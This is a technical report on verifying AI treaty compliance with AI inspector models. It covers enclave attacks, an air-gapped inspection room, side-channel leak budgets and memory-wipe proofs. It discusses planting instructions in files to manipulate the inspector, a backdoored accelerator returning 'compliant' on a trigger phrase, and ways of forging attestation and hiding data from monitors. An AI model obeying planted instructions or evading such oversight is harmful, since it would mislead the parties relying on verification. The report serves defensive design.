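Rowstron relies on records mainly to deter planted instructions. The inspector has to read raw files, so Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep a malicious sentence away from it. But the host must put the sentence in the files before the audit begins, and if the inspector reads it, it becomes part of the signed chain as permanent evidence against the host. The inspecting party can also ask the inspector directly whether the files contain such an attack, though an inspector that has already been manipulated may not answer correctly.

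The host controls the evidence because it keeps the log and holds the only private key that opens the report. In a commercial dispute, a judge could order the company to produce both, and the signed chain value would show whether it had changed anything. No court could reliably compel a state such as the United States or China to do the same. A state that had cheated could destroy its log and key, leaving its opponent with valid certificates and a report that nobody can open.

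The report also helps the host learn how to pass the next inspection, because it contains every question and the inspector's reasons for each answer. During the audit, the host can already see which files the inspector requests. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids revealing this in its design for searching a private database by having the model read every record in the same fixed order. For a large archive of code and logs, that would take far longer than a targeted search.

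For the host, the worst feature of Rowstron's design is the encrypted copy that goes to the inspecting party. It contains the text of the files the inspector read, so even if the enclave were completely wiped, a rival would still hold the secrets, protected only by encryption. The rival could keep the copy for decades in case it obtained the key or broke the cipher. It would be safer to keep the only encrypted report at the inspection site, under joint guard and with its key divided. The inspecting party would take home only the fingerprint, which is enough to detect a substituted report. Neither design sets a date for destroying the report, so the parties would also have to agree on one.

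## When the host can touch the chip: physical attacks on enclaves

Rowstron and Rinberg both rely on an enclave to keep the inspector's data from the machine's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclave technology in AMD's server processors, says that users must still trust AMD's chips and keys, and must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually houses the machine and runs its software, so customers trust the company not to attack the hardware even though they don't trust it as the software's operator.

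A company renting a server can accept that, but in a treaty inspection the owner of the building is the opponent and may have months alone with the machine. The chip maker is a second problem. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid reports for any software without having the chip, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. If the American government obtained a certificate for a new key from Intel or AMD, China could not find out.

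### Memory outside the processor

A server's main memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, so an enclave's encrypted data constantly leaves the processor. Intel's early enclaves for desktop computers varied the encryption with every write and could detect when someone had put old data back in memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that server chips dropped both protections to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The old 512 MB limit would hold less than half a per cent of the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example.

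This section covers three server technologies: Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. Their encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address, under the same key, always has the same encrypted form. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can therefore still recognise repeated values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a root cause of two of the attacks below. The processor also has no guarantee of freshness, so it cannot tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

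In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) tampered with the small chip on a memory module that records the module's size. This made the processor treat the module as larger than it was, so two addresses led to the same physical location. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the team could fake attestation reports and insert back doors into any virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. AMD published firmware fixes in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, and processors now check for duplicate addresses.

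Battering RAM, by some of the same researchers, gets past that check with an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. The researchers say the board turns malicious later, "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, the university where several of them work, concludes that the software fixes left the underlying hardware exposed.

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that read memory traffic without altering it. The researchers worked out Intel's attestation keys by comparing encrypted values with a dictionary of known ones. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. With a stolen key, they could sign a report for any software on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own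 and ran AI workloads without an enclave.

DDRop, the latest of the five, makes writes to memory disappear. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it on Intel TDX to make a readable copy of a victim's memory and then restore the machine, leaving no sign of tampering visible to the victim. They also gave a backdoored virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. The researchers showed the memory theft only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The forgery also works in the stricter mode.

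| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What it exposed | Forged attestation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Protected virtual machines | Yes | AMD rated it 5.3 out of 10 and issued firmware fixes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected memory | Yes | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
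| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Yes | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Yes, for Intel | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
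| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Memory of TDX virtual machines | Yes, for TDX | The researchers warned Intel and AMD before publishing |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) also describe the 2025 attacks on DDR4. All five attacks require access to the hardware, but only briefly. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes an estimate of three minutes for the same attack.

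The manufacturers have been open about this limit. AMD announced no fix after TEE.fail because its published threat model excludes physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). It gave the same reason after Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also left the company's position unchanged. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can alter the encryption engine in its current processors, so those chips will always have the weakness.

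### Attacks that need no screwdriver

A host in a treaty inspection may also control the software around the enclave. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's technology that diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks then succeed while critical memory protections remain off, so the host can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers *SKYFALL*, an attack that recovers data a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

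*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

The protocol that connects a user to an enclave can also fail even when the chip works correctly. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a user could check a genuine server but send data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

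*Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. WireTap and TEE.fail have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although both attacks extracted attestation keys. Two rival states therefore could not use the catalogue to judge whether an enclave was safe for an inspection.

### A false machine that keeps everything

The inspecting party might release the decryption key for its inspector model only to an enclave with the right attestation report. A host with a stolen attestation key could produce that report on an ordinary computer, receive the decryption key, and keep the model and its test questions indefinitely. If the agreed program was supposed to send a signed message after overwriting its data, the host could send that message too, and it could return a result of "compliant" without reading any logs.

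The WireTap researchers demonstrated the first part of this on a real system. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private computations, and the network sent them the seed for its shared secrets. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* quotes their FAQ, which explains that an attacker can pass as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without protection.

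The host doesn't have to steal the key from the inspection machine. It could attack a spare server in its own laboratory and use that server's key, unless the parties had agreed in advance which individual processors to accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of accepted processors, limited to those in physically secure places. The host would then have to attack the approved machine itself, where guards and seals might stop it.

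Cryptographic erasure has a different weakness: a host could record encrypted data as it travels to the memory modules and keep the recording after the enclave shuts down. The recording stays protected only as long as no copy of the memory key exists. Keys that survive a restart are more exposed. If a program derives its storage key from a root secret like the Milan seed, anyone who extracts the seed years later could derive the same key and read everything encrypted under it. Rinberg's design would need particular care here because it ties a long-lived private key to one chip.

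Deterministic encryption leaks some information even to an observer who doesn't have the key. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time. A block that holds only a yes-or-no flag has two possible encrypted forms, which the observer can learn to tell apart. A block of four tokens, at 17 bits each, has 2⁶⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10²⁰, far too many to list. A recording would therefore expose flags and counters more easily than the text of the logs. It could also expose a cryptographic key if a program uses the key in small pieces, and that key might decrypt the text.

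DDRop affects erasure more directly, because overwriting memory is itself a series of writes. If an interposer drops them, the old encrypted data stays in place and the program receives no error. The program could guard against this by writing fresh random numbers and reading them back from the memory modules, bypassing the processor's cache. A mismatch would reveal the dropped write, but the test would not detect a copy the host had already recorded.

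The published interposers do not reach an accelerator's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip and would hold the inspector's key-value cache. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues list closely integrated memory as one of two principled defences, though its size is limited. Integrated memory doesn't help against a false machine, which can hold the cache in any kind of memory.

### Guards, seals and rival governments

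Gloria Z considers today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" for a treaty, and says extracting keys from memory traffic is relatively easy in that setting. But she calls the flaws "numerous and fixable" and expects years of hostile testing to remove many of them. She is less sure about the manufacturers' control of the keys. Possible remedies include chip designs that anyone can inspect, and identities based on random variations in each chip instead of a key the manufacturer installed. These are her own views and not necessarily MIRI's.

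She is optimistic largely because AI companies already want private computing and will pay to improve it. She concedes that a company gains little from defending its product against a hostile state, so the market may produce much weaker protection than a treaty needs. She also notes that an enclave reports only on itself. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the host secretly diverts 1 per cent of them, the diverted chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

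The Ritual engineer makes the best case for relying on guarded buildings. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. To use an interposer there, an attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. *TEE Anchor* agrees that machines in guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine should vouch for it. This already seems good enough for some commercial uses. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted computing helps to build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain.

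That argument depends on whom the guards work for. The essay notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Its author suspects, without proof, that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. If so, a government that could compel both the chip maker and the cloud company would have the encrypted data and the means to read it. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues also list government compulsion and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker might reach a server.

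Rival states would have to guard the machine together. They could also choose it at random, as with a warhead barrier, and X-ray its memory slots for hidden boards. Tamper sensors would add further protection. AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are made for edge devices, so they look better suited to running the small program that filters the verdict than to running a 70-billion-parameter inspector.

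An enclave would be a useful second barrier under joint guard, for instance if a guard looked away for a few minutes. The host still could not be left in charge of the surrounding software, because the enclave would need protection from attacks like Mior. Without joint guard, the evidence from 2024 to 2026 gives an inspecting party little reason to believe a report from a machine in its rival's building.

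The Ritual engineer observes that if several operators run the same program in separate enclaves, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but the secret can leak from any operator that holds it. A second enclave on the inspecting party's territory could catch a forged "compliant" verdict, but it would also put the inspected party's training logs and code on hardware that its rival controls.

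## An air-gapped inspection room with no chip that both sides must trust

In a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes a way to compare the results of several machines without sending secrets to a rival's territory. All the machines sit in one guarded, air-gapped room inside the inspected party's data centre. Each party trusts only its own machine. Cankaya published the design in June 2026 as a draft for specialists to correct, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

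### From a challenge to a verdict

The room checks samples from a record that other equipment in the data centre makes continuously. Suppose two states have agreed to run only approved models, and only for permitted purposes. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, computes a hash of each short stretch of requests and answers. The inspecting party receives only the hashes. The inspected party stores the traffic and a list of what each stretch contains. If it later altered the traffic, the traffic would no longer match the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a tap in detail.

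One inspection then has seven steps:

1. The inspecting party picks some of the hashes and sends them into the room over a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. The inspected party supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Glass splitters send identical copies to at least three machines, which belong to the inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party.
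3. Each machine hashes the traffic again, checks the result against the challenge, and reassembles the original request and answer.
4. Each machine runs the declared model on the request to see whether it produces the recorded answer.
5. Each machine screens the work for violations. Ordinary code can check whether a model is on the approved list, but judging whether a conversation served a banned purpose may take an AI inspector.
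6. The machines compare their outputs, and nothing leaves unless they all agree.
7. A converter sends the verdict out as a fresh signal, and a final splitter gives both sides the same copy.

If the machines find nothing wrong, the verdict could consist of the challenged hashes alone. If they find a violation, the verdict could point to the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

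An inspected party that cannot produce traffic matching a hash fails. The parties investigate if the machines disagree or if the rerun gives a different answer, since the settings may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the data centre may have run something else. Requiring unanimity stops any one party from forcing a false "compliant", but it also gives each party a veto. A guilty host could make its own machine disagree every time, but this would lead to an investigation rather than a pass.

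### Why both sides can check glass

Harack, Trager and colleagues report in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Taking a few chips apart does not show that the rest are safe, because no known test proves that two chips are identical. Cankaya adds that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout.

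A fibre splitter has no circuits where anything could be hidden. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light entering one leaves through both. Inspectors can check the join with a microscope. For a destructive test, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The one-way link is almost as simple. It has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the inspected party can put splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for any signal going the wrong way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends one-way links for protecting AI models from hostile states and concludes that such data centers could be built today with proven technology. That supports the choice of components, but a data center with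 one owner does not have to satisfy two rivals, as the inspection room does.

A splitter gives the inspected party a copy of everything the inspecting party's machine tries to send. The inspected party computes what the output should be and checks that the two match. A malicious transmitter could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light without changing the bits. The inspected party therefore runs a converter that turns the light into an electrical signal and then back into light with its own laser and timing, which removes any message hidden in the original light.

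The inspecting party's rival could use the converter to change the verdict. To catch this, another splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the inspecting party's machine, which compares the copy with the signal it originally sent.

### A small device in charge of a powerful one

Rerunning a large model takes AI accelerators, which are far too complex for either state to verify. Cankaya divides each party's machine into an "executor", which contains the accelerators, and an "instructor", a small circuit that its owner designs and makes domestically. The instructor gives the executor the model and the request but not the recorded answer, which a sabotaged executor could copy. The executor can therefore match the record only by doing the computation. The instructor then compares the executor's answer with the recorded one.

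Because the instructor does so little, it can use older and slower chips. China could therefore make its own instructor and pair it with American accelerators, whose security features China would have no reason to trust. Cankaya cites a research prototype, TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" checks a larger processor's work before releasing the output. The sentry's circuit takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make mathematical proofs of its behaviour practical.

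Withholding the answer works less well when an AI inspector must make a judgement. An executor has almost no chance of guessing a 500-token answer, but a verdict has only two or three possible values, and the instructor has no recorded verdict to compare it with. A sabotaged accelerator could return "compliant" whenever a certain phrase appeared. The other two machines would expose this only if their accelerators lacked the same flaw, so the three parties should not all buy from one manufacturer.

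Comparing verdicts also requires the inspected party to have a copy of the inspector model and its instructions, because the three machines will agree reliably only if they all run the same model with the same instructions. The inspected party can then practise against them, as it could with Rinberg's open models. The design protects the inspected party's records much better than the inspecting party's test questions.

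### How much may leak

Data could also bypass the cables altogether. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possible routes, which include radio waves, power lines, and sound in metal or cooling water. In one experiment, radio emissions from ordinary memory chips carried 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete. The most that any such channel can carry is

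*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal and jammers add noise. To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. The operator of a jammer knows what noise it produces and can subtract it, so its own sensors can still pick up a hidden transmitter.

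MIRI estimates that equipment of this kind would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks of accelerators worth $32 million. The estimate assumes the parties will tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second. That tolerance is reasonable for the data centre as a whole, where the fear is that the host will secretly move models or results past the network taps. At 5,000 bits per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years to move.

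The main fear in the inspection room is that the inspecting party's machine will send out what it reads. At the same 5,000 bits per second, the 280 kB of tokens in the earlier example would leak in under eight minutes, and even a few bits could matter. The room therefore needs much stricter protection than the data centre, which is more practical because the room may hold only three racks.

Deliberate faults by the inspecting party's machine are harder to prevent than radio leaks. Cankaya counts each fault that blocks a verdict as one leaked bit and proposes a limit on these faults. A party that exceeds the limit would come under suspicion.

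A fault can carry more than one bit if the machine can choose which of many inspections to spoil. Suppose the room carries out 10,000 inspections a day and the budget allows one fault. The machine can spoil any one of them or none, which gives 10,001 possible signals, or about 13 bits. With three faults allowed, the machine can send about 37 bits. More inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they also let each fault carry more information.

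Cankaya and colleagues make a similar calculation for leaks from the data centre. A host that pretends its hardware has failed can choose where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, and that choice also conveys about 13 bits. They expect about 96 genuine failures a day among 200,000 accelerators, enough to hide fake ones that leak roughly 1,000 bits a day. One remedy they suggest is for the tap to add fake failures that an outsider cannot tell from real ones.

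The parties cannot set the budget at zero, because machines also break when nobody is cheating. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues use, one per 50,000 accelerator-hours, three racks of 72 accelerators each would have a failure about every ten days. The room could instead release one verdict a day for the whole batch, either "all compliant" or "not all compliant". This would hide which inspection had failed and cut the leak to one bit a day. But the inspecting party would wait up to a day to learn of a violation and would need a further procedure to locate it.

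### The Glass Perimeter and larger enclosures

*If you can't trust then verify* presents "Glass Perimeter", a simplified version of Cankaya's design. Only two machines routinely examine the data, one for each side. A neutral third party's computer sits in the same room and receives the data only if a check fails. This arrangement creates one fewer copy of the secret in ordinary use and relies less on a third state's honesty. But two machines cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, and both sides must guard the third computer while it is idle.

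The proposal also gives a rule for how many samples to check. If *n* random checks find no violation, the inspecting party can be 95 per cent sure that less than about 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. So 300 clean checks put the limit at 1 per cent, and 10,000 lower it to 0.03 per cent. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, but the same percentage allows more cheating in a larger one. One per cent of 200,000 accelerators is 2,000 working full time, and 0.03 per cent is 60.

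Harack and colleagues consider how much hardware to put inside one sealed boundary:

| Enclosure | What it holds | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod | Dozens to hundreds of accelerators | Matches the group of chips that runs or trains one model | Inspectors may have to watch every repair |
| Shipping container | One or more pods | An army can move it and keep its location secret | Repairs may require another full inspection |
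| Data centre | A whole building | One boundary covers all the computing | Inspectors cannot see what happens inside |
| Hardware verification facility | Equipment awaiting approval | Engineers from both sides can test it together | Both sides must secure the building |

Cankaya's inspection room would be about the size of a pod or a few pods. It would have the same problem with repairs, made worse because a technician could carry a secret out in a failed part.

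### False alarms and exact reruns

Cankaya relies on deterrence. A state will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. Readers of a version Cankaya posted on an online forum objected that deterrence works only if alarms reliably indicate cheating. AI inspectors will sometimes flag innocent work, and a cheating state could hide among the false alarms until its rival learned to ignore every alarm. Cankaya's paper acknowledges the problem. It calls for tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms, followed by an agreed series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, but it does not specify the investigations.

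Counting alarms over time would help reveal violations. Suppose the inspector carries out 10,000 inspections a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, which produces ten false alarms a day, and real violations add three more. Those three are hard to notice on any one day, because random variation is also about three. Over 30 days, the violations would add 90 alarms to an expected 300, while random variation would be only about 17. The inspecting party would notice the increase if it knew the normal rate of false alarms. A host could make that rate harder to estimate by changing the mix of innocent work it runs.

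Another reader argued that exact reruns would force companies to rebuild their software, since a single unpredictable component would change the result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits, and those small differences can change a word in the answer. Cankaya replied that a given setup normally produces the same result every time. Repeating it requires knowing the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the host can log it as a single number.

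Experimental evidence supports this reply. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) used software that imitates several types of NVIDIA chip to reproduce the outputs of language models exactly. The three parties could therefore use different hardware and still get identical answers. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

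Exactness matters because any tolerance for mismatches lets the host hide data in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best inexact check still lets through about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Across 200,000 busy accelerators, that is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Checking a limit on training runs, as in the report's first example, is therefore harder. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that rerunning part of a large training run could occupy the whole data centre. It suggests training methods in which separate groups of chips work independently for long periods, so that the room could rerun one group's share. Without a rerun, an AI inspector in the room could still read training logs and code, but it would have much weaker evidence that the logs were true. The room also cannot detect computing that never passes through its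 taps. Cankaya agrees that finding undeclared data centres is an essential problem but leaves it outside the design.

### Power and installation

Cankaya lists the power supply and the installation of the machines as open questions. A program can send about 1,000 bits per second out of the room along a power cable by varying how hard a processor works. Filters block fast signals, but slow ones can still pass because the filters must let the mains current through. MIRI expects that adding noise could reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. Even ten bits per second is 36,000 bits an hour, although the inspecting party would need a listener on the line in its rival's territory to receive them.

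The room could run on batteries during an inspection, as the UK-Norway warhead barrier did. A rack of 72 current accelerators draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so running it for an hour would take more energy than most electric-car batteries hold. But the machines do not need to be fast, because no customer is waiting for the answer, and a smaller set could check fewer samples. The cooling system would need as much attention as the power supply.

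Installation raises the old problem of who examines the equipment last. At the hardware verification facility that Harack and colleagues propose, engineers from both sides would avoid this problem by testing the equipment at the same time. They would then have to accompany it to the room and watch it being wired in. Joint inspection could not show what was inside the chips, so each side would still rely on its own instructor.

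### What happens to the machines afterwards

Cankaya's paper says that a full design must secure the hardware at every stage of its life, but does not work out those stages. Reusing the machines is the only practical choice for routine inspections, since nobody could replace them after each of several thousand checks a day. But a malicious machine could then store secrets from a month of inspections and use its next deliberate fault to reveal the most valuable one. Cutting the power between batches and restarting from read-only storage would remove most of what the machine held in memory.

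Erasing the machines quickly does not destroy the evidence, because the inspected party still has the original traffic and the inspecting party still has the hashes. If an inspection is disputed, fresh machines can repeat it. This avoids much of the conflict between erasure and appeals in Rowstron's and Rinberg's designs. However, the inspected party must keep its records until the time for disputes has passed, and losing them would count as a failed inspection.

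Wiping becomes harder to prove when the machines are retired. The design assumes that neither side can inspect the other's chips, so the inspected party cannot be sure how much memory an instructor has when its rival designed and built it. A successful wipe would show that the declared memory was clean, but it would not rule out undeclared memory.

The inspected party would therefore want the used machines to stay in its building, as with used warhead equipment. The inspecting party could accept this more easily than under most other designs, because the inspected party already has a copy of the inspector model. The inspecting party would still need to protect the key its machine uses to sign verdicts and the instructor's circuit. It could cancel the key by announcing that it will accept no more signatures from it. The inspected party could study the circuit for flaws to exploit in the next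 one.

Both sides could deal with these concerns by shredding the instructors, disks and firmware chips together and leaving the accelerators with the inspected party. Any secrets still in the accelerators would then remain with their owner. Destroying everything would be simpler to supervise. At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, three racks would cost $12 million, about 0.1 per cent of the price of the 200,000 accelerators they help to check. The parties could afford that once a year but not after every inspection.

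These choices assume that the room is inside the inspected party's data centre. Harack and colleagues prefer a data centre on neutral ground, where the inspected party sends its records in encrypted form and the operators verifiably delete them after the checks. A single neutral site could serve many data centres, whereas Cankaya's plan might need a guarded room in each, and secrets could leak from any of those rooms. But an incomplete wipe at a neutral site would leave one state's secrets in a building it did not control, so that site would need much stronger proof of erasure.

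## Proving that memory was overwritten: the 2026 wiping experiments

Ordinary erasing software gives a rival no reason to believe that the data is gone. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) points out that all such software deletes the data and returns one bit, success or failure, which the user has to take on trust. A proof of secure erasure replaces that bit with a test that a device can pass only by filling its memory with something else. The method began with cheap wireless sensors, and in 2026 engineers tried it on the kind of hardware that would run an AI inspector.

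### Sensors full of noise

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik looked for a way to clear malicious code from sensors that had no security chip. In their basic protocol, the tester sends the sensor as many random bits as its memory can hold, then asks for them back. A sensor that returns every bit had no room for anything else, however fast it computes.

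Sending everything twice is slow over a weak radio link, so Perito and Tsudik shortened the sensor's reply to a hash of the random bits. The hash needs a key, and the last bits of the transmission serve as that key. The sensor cannot start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. With an ordinary hash, the sensor could process the bits as they arrived and never store them. On a sensor with 644 kB of memory, the transmission took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took another 28.

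The proof assumes that the sensor gets no outside help, so Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming its radio. It also assumes that nobody has altered the hardware, because no software test can rule out secretly added memory.

### Noise that the device makes for itself

Later designs avoid the long transmission by having the device use a short random seed to generate the data that fills its memory. A cheating device could keep only the seed, discard the data and recompute whatever the tester asks for, so recomputing the data must take much longer than looking it up.

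Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, achieve this with a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. Each node has a label, which the device computes by hashing the node's number together with the labels of the nodes that point to it. Four nodes are enough to show how this works:

*L₁* = *H*(1),
*L₂* = *H*(2 ‖ *L₁*),
*L₃* = *H*(3 ‖ *L₁* ‖ *L₂*),
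*L₄* = *H*(4 ‖ *L₂* ‖ *L₃*).

The hash function *H* depends on the tester's seed, so nobody can prepare the labels in advance. The device computes all four but keeps only *L₃* and *L₄*, which fill its memory. The tester then asks for one of these two at random. An honest device looks it up. A cheat that uses half the memory to hide a secret has room for only one label:

| Label the cheat keeps | Hashes needed to produce *L₃* | Hashes needed to produce *L₄* |
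|---|---|---|
| *L₁* | 2 | 3 |
| *L₂* | 2 | 3 |
| *L₃* | 0 | 3 |
| *L₄* | 3 | 0 |

A cheat that keeps *L₃*, for example, has to compute *L₁*, then *L₂*, then *L₄*. Extra processors do not help, because each hash depends on the result of the one before. Whichever label the cheat keeps, one of the two questions takes three hashes in a row. If the tester's time limit allows only two, the cheat fails whenever that question comes up, which is half the time. Its chance of passing ten questions is below one in a thousand. *L₁* would be useless as filling because anyone with the seed can rebuild it in one hash.

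The general condition for security is

*q* < γ,

where *q* is the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the time limit and γ is the number it needs, one after another, to rebuild a missing label. If the condition holds, a cheat that fills only a fraction *f* of the memory passes *r* questions with a probability of about *f*ʳ. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of 6 KB of malicious code in a device with 100 KB of memory. After 112 questions, the code's chance of escaping is 0.94¹¹², or about one in a thousand.

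The time limit also blocks distant accomplices. Bursuc and colleagues let an outside accomplice talk to the device between questions, as long as they are too far away to answer a question in time. A nearby accomplice could still defeat the test.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop as the tester. An earlier graph design was among the fastest, but it guaranteed the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. The designs by Bursuc and colleagues guaranteed the erasure of 90 per cent with 71 questions, and the two that use graphs took between 7 and 31 seconds to clear 2 to 8 KB. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would take hundreds of questions. No protocol was best in every setting, but where the connection to the device was fast and cheap, sending the random data from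 outside was usually better than generating it on the device.

### From a Raspberry Pi to data-centre hardware

The engineering company Amodo Design adapted the graph method to AI servers. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports the experiments. Amodo wanted the wipe to help show that the owner of a computing cluster had declared all the work the cluster was doing.

Its engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, with 2 GB of memory and a solid-state disk attached. The operating system decides which physical memory an ordinary program writes to, so the engineers built the eraser into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux, which the Pi loaded over a network. The machine crashed when they misjudged which areas were safe to overwrite. The working version wiped the whole disk and more than 1,900 MB of the memory.

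They then measured hashing speeds on a server with NVIDIA's H200 accelerators. The fastest suitable function on the main processor ran 40.9 million times a second. With labels of 32 bytes, filling 130 GiB takes

130 × 2³⁰ / 32 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁹ labels.

A single graph of that size needs about 9.1 × 10¹² hashes, or 2,084 for every label the device keeps. Most of its nodes are scaffolding, like *L₁* and *L₂* in the small example, and exist only to make the stored labels slow to rebuild. At the measured speed, the fill would take

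9.1 × 10¹² / (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

which is more than 61 hours.

Smaller graphs need less scaffolding, so Amodo divided the memory into chunks and gave each chunk its own graph. The time limit sets the smallest safe size. Amodo allowed one millisecond per answer, which gives a cheat time for

*q* = 40.9 × 10⁶ × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

In this construction γ must be a power of two, and the next one up is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Each graph then produces 65,536 usable labels, which fill 2 MiB.

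The scaffolding per label grows roughly with the square of the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels, so going from about 2³² labels to 2¹⁶ cuts the work to a quarter, or about 15 hours. If 32 processor threads each worked on separate chunks at the measured speed, the fill would take about half an hour. samdorey estimates that wiping all the volatile memory in a GB200 compute tray, a server unit in a rack of newer NVIDIA hardware, would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. This figure is scaled up from measurements on the H200 server, not measured on a GB200.

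Amodo corrected its first results because the original analysis left out part of the rule that only labels that are slow to rebuild may count as filling. This would have let a cheater discard some of the quick-to-rebuild labels, use the space for something else and recompute the labels when asked. The figures above come from the corrected analysis.

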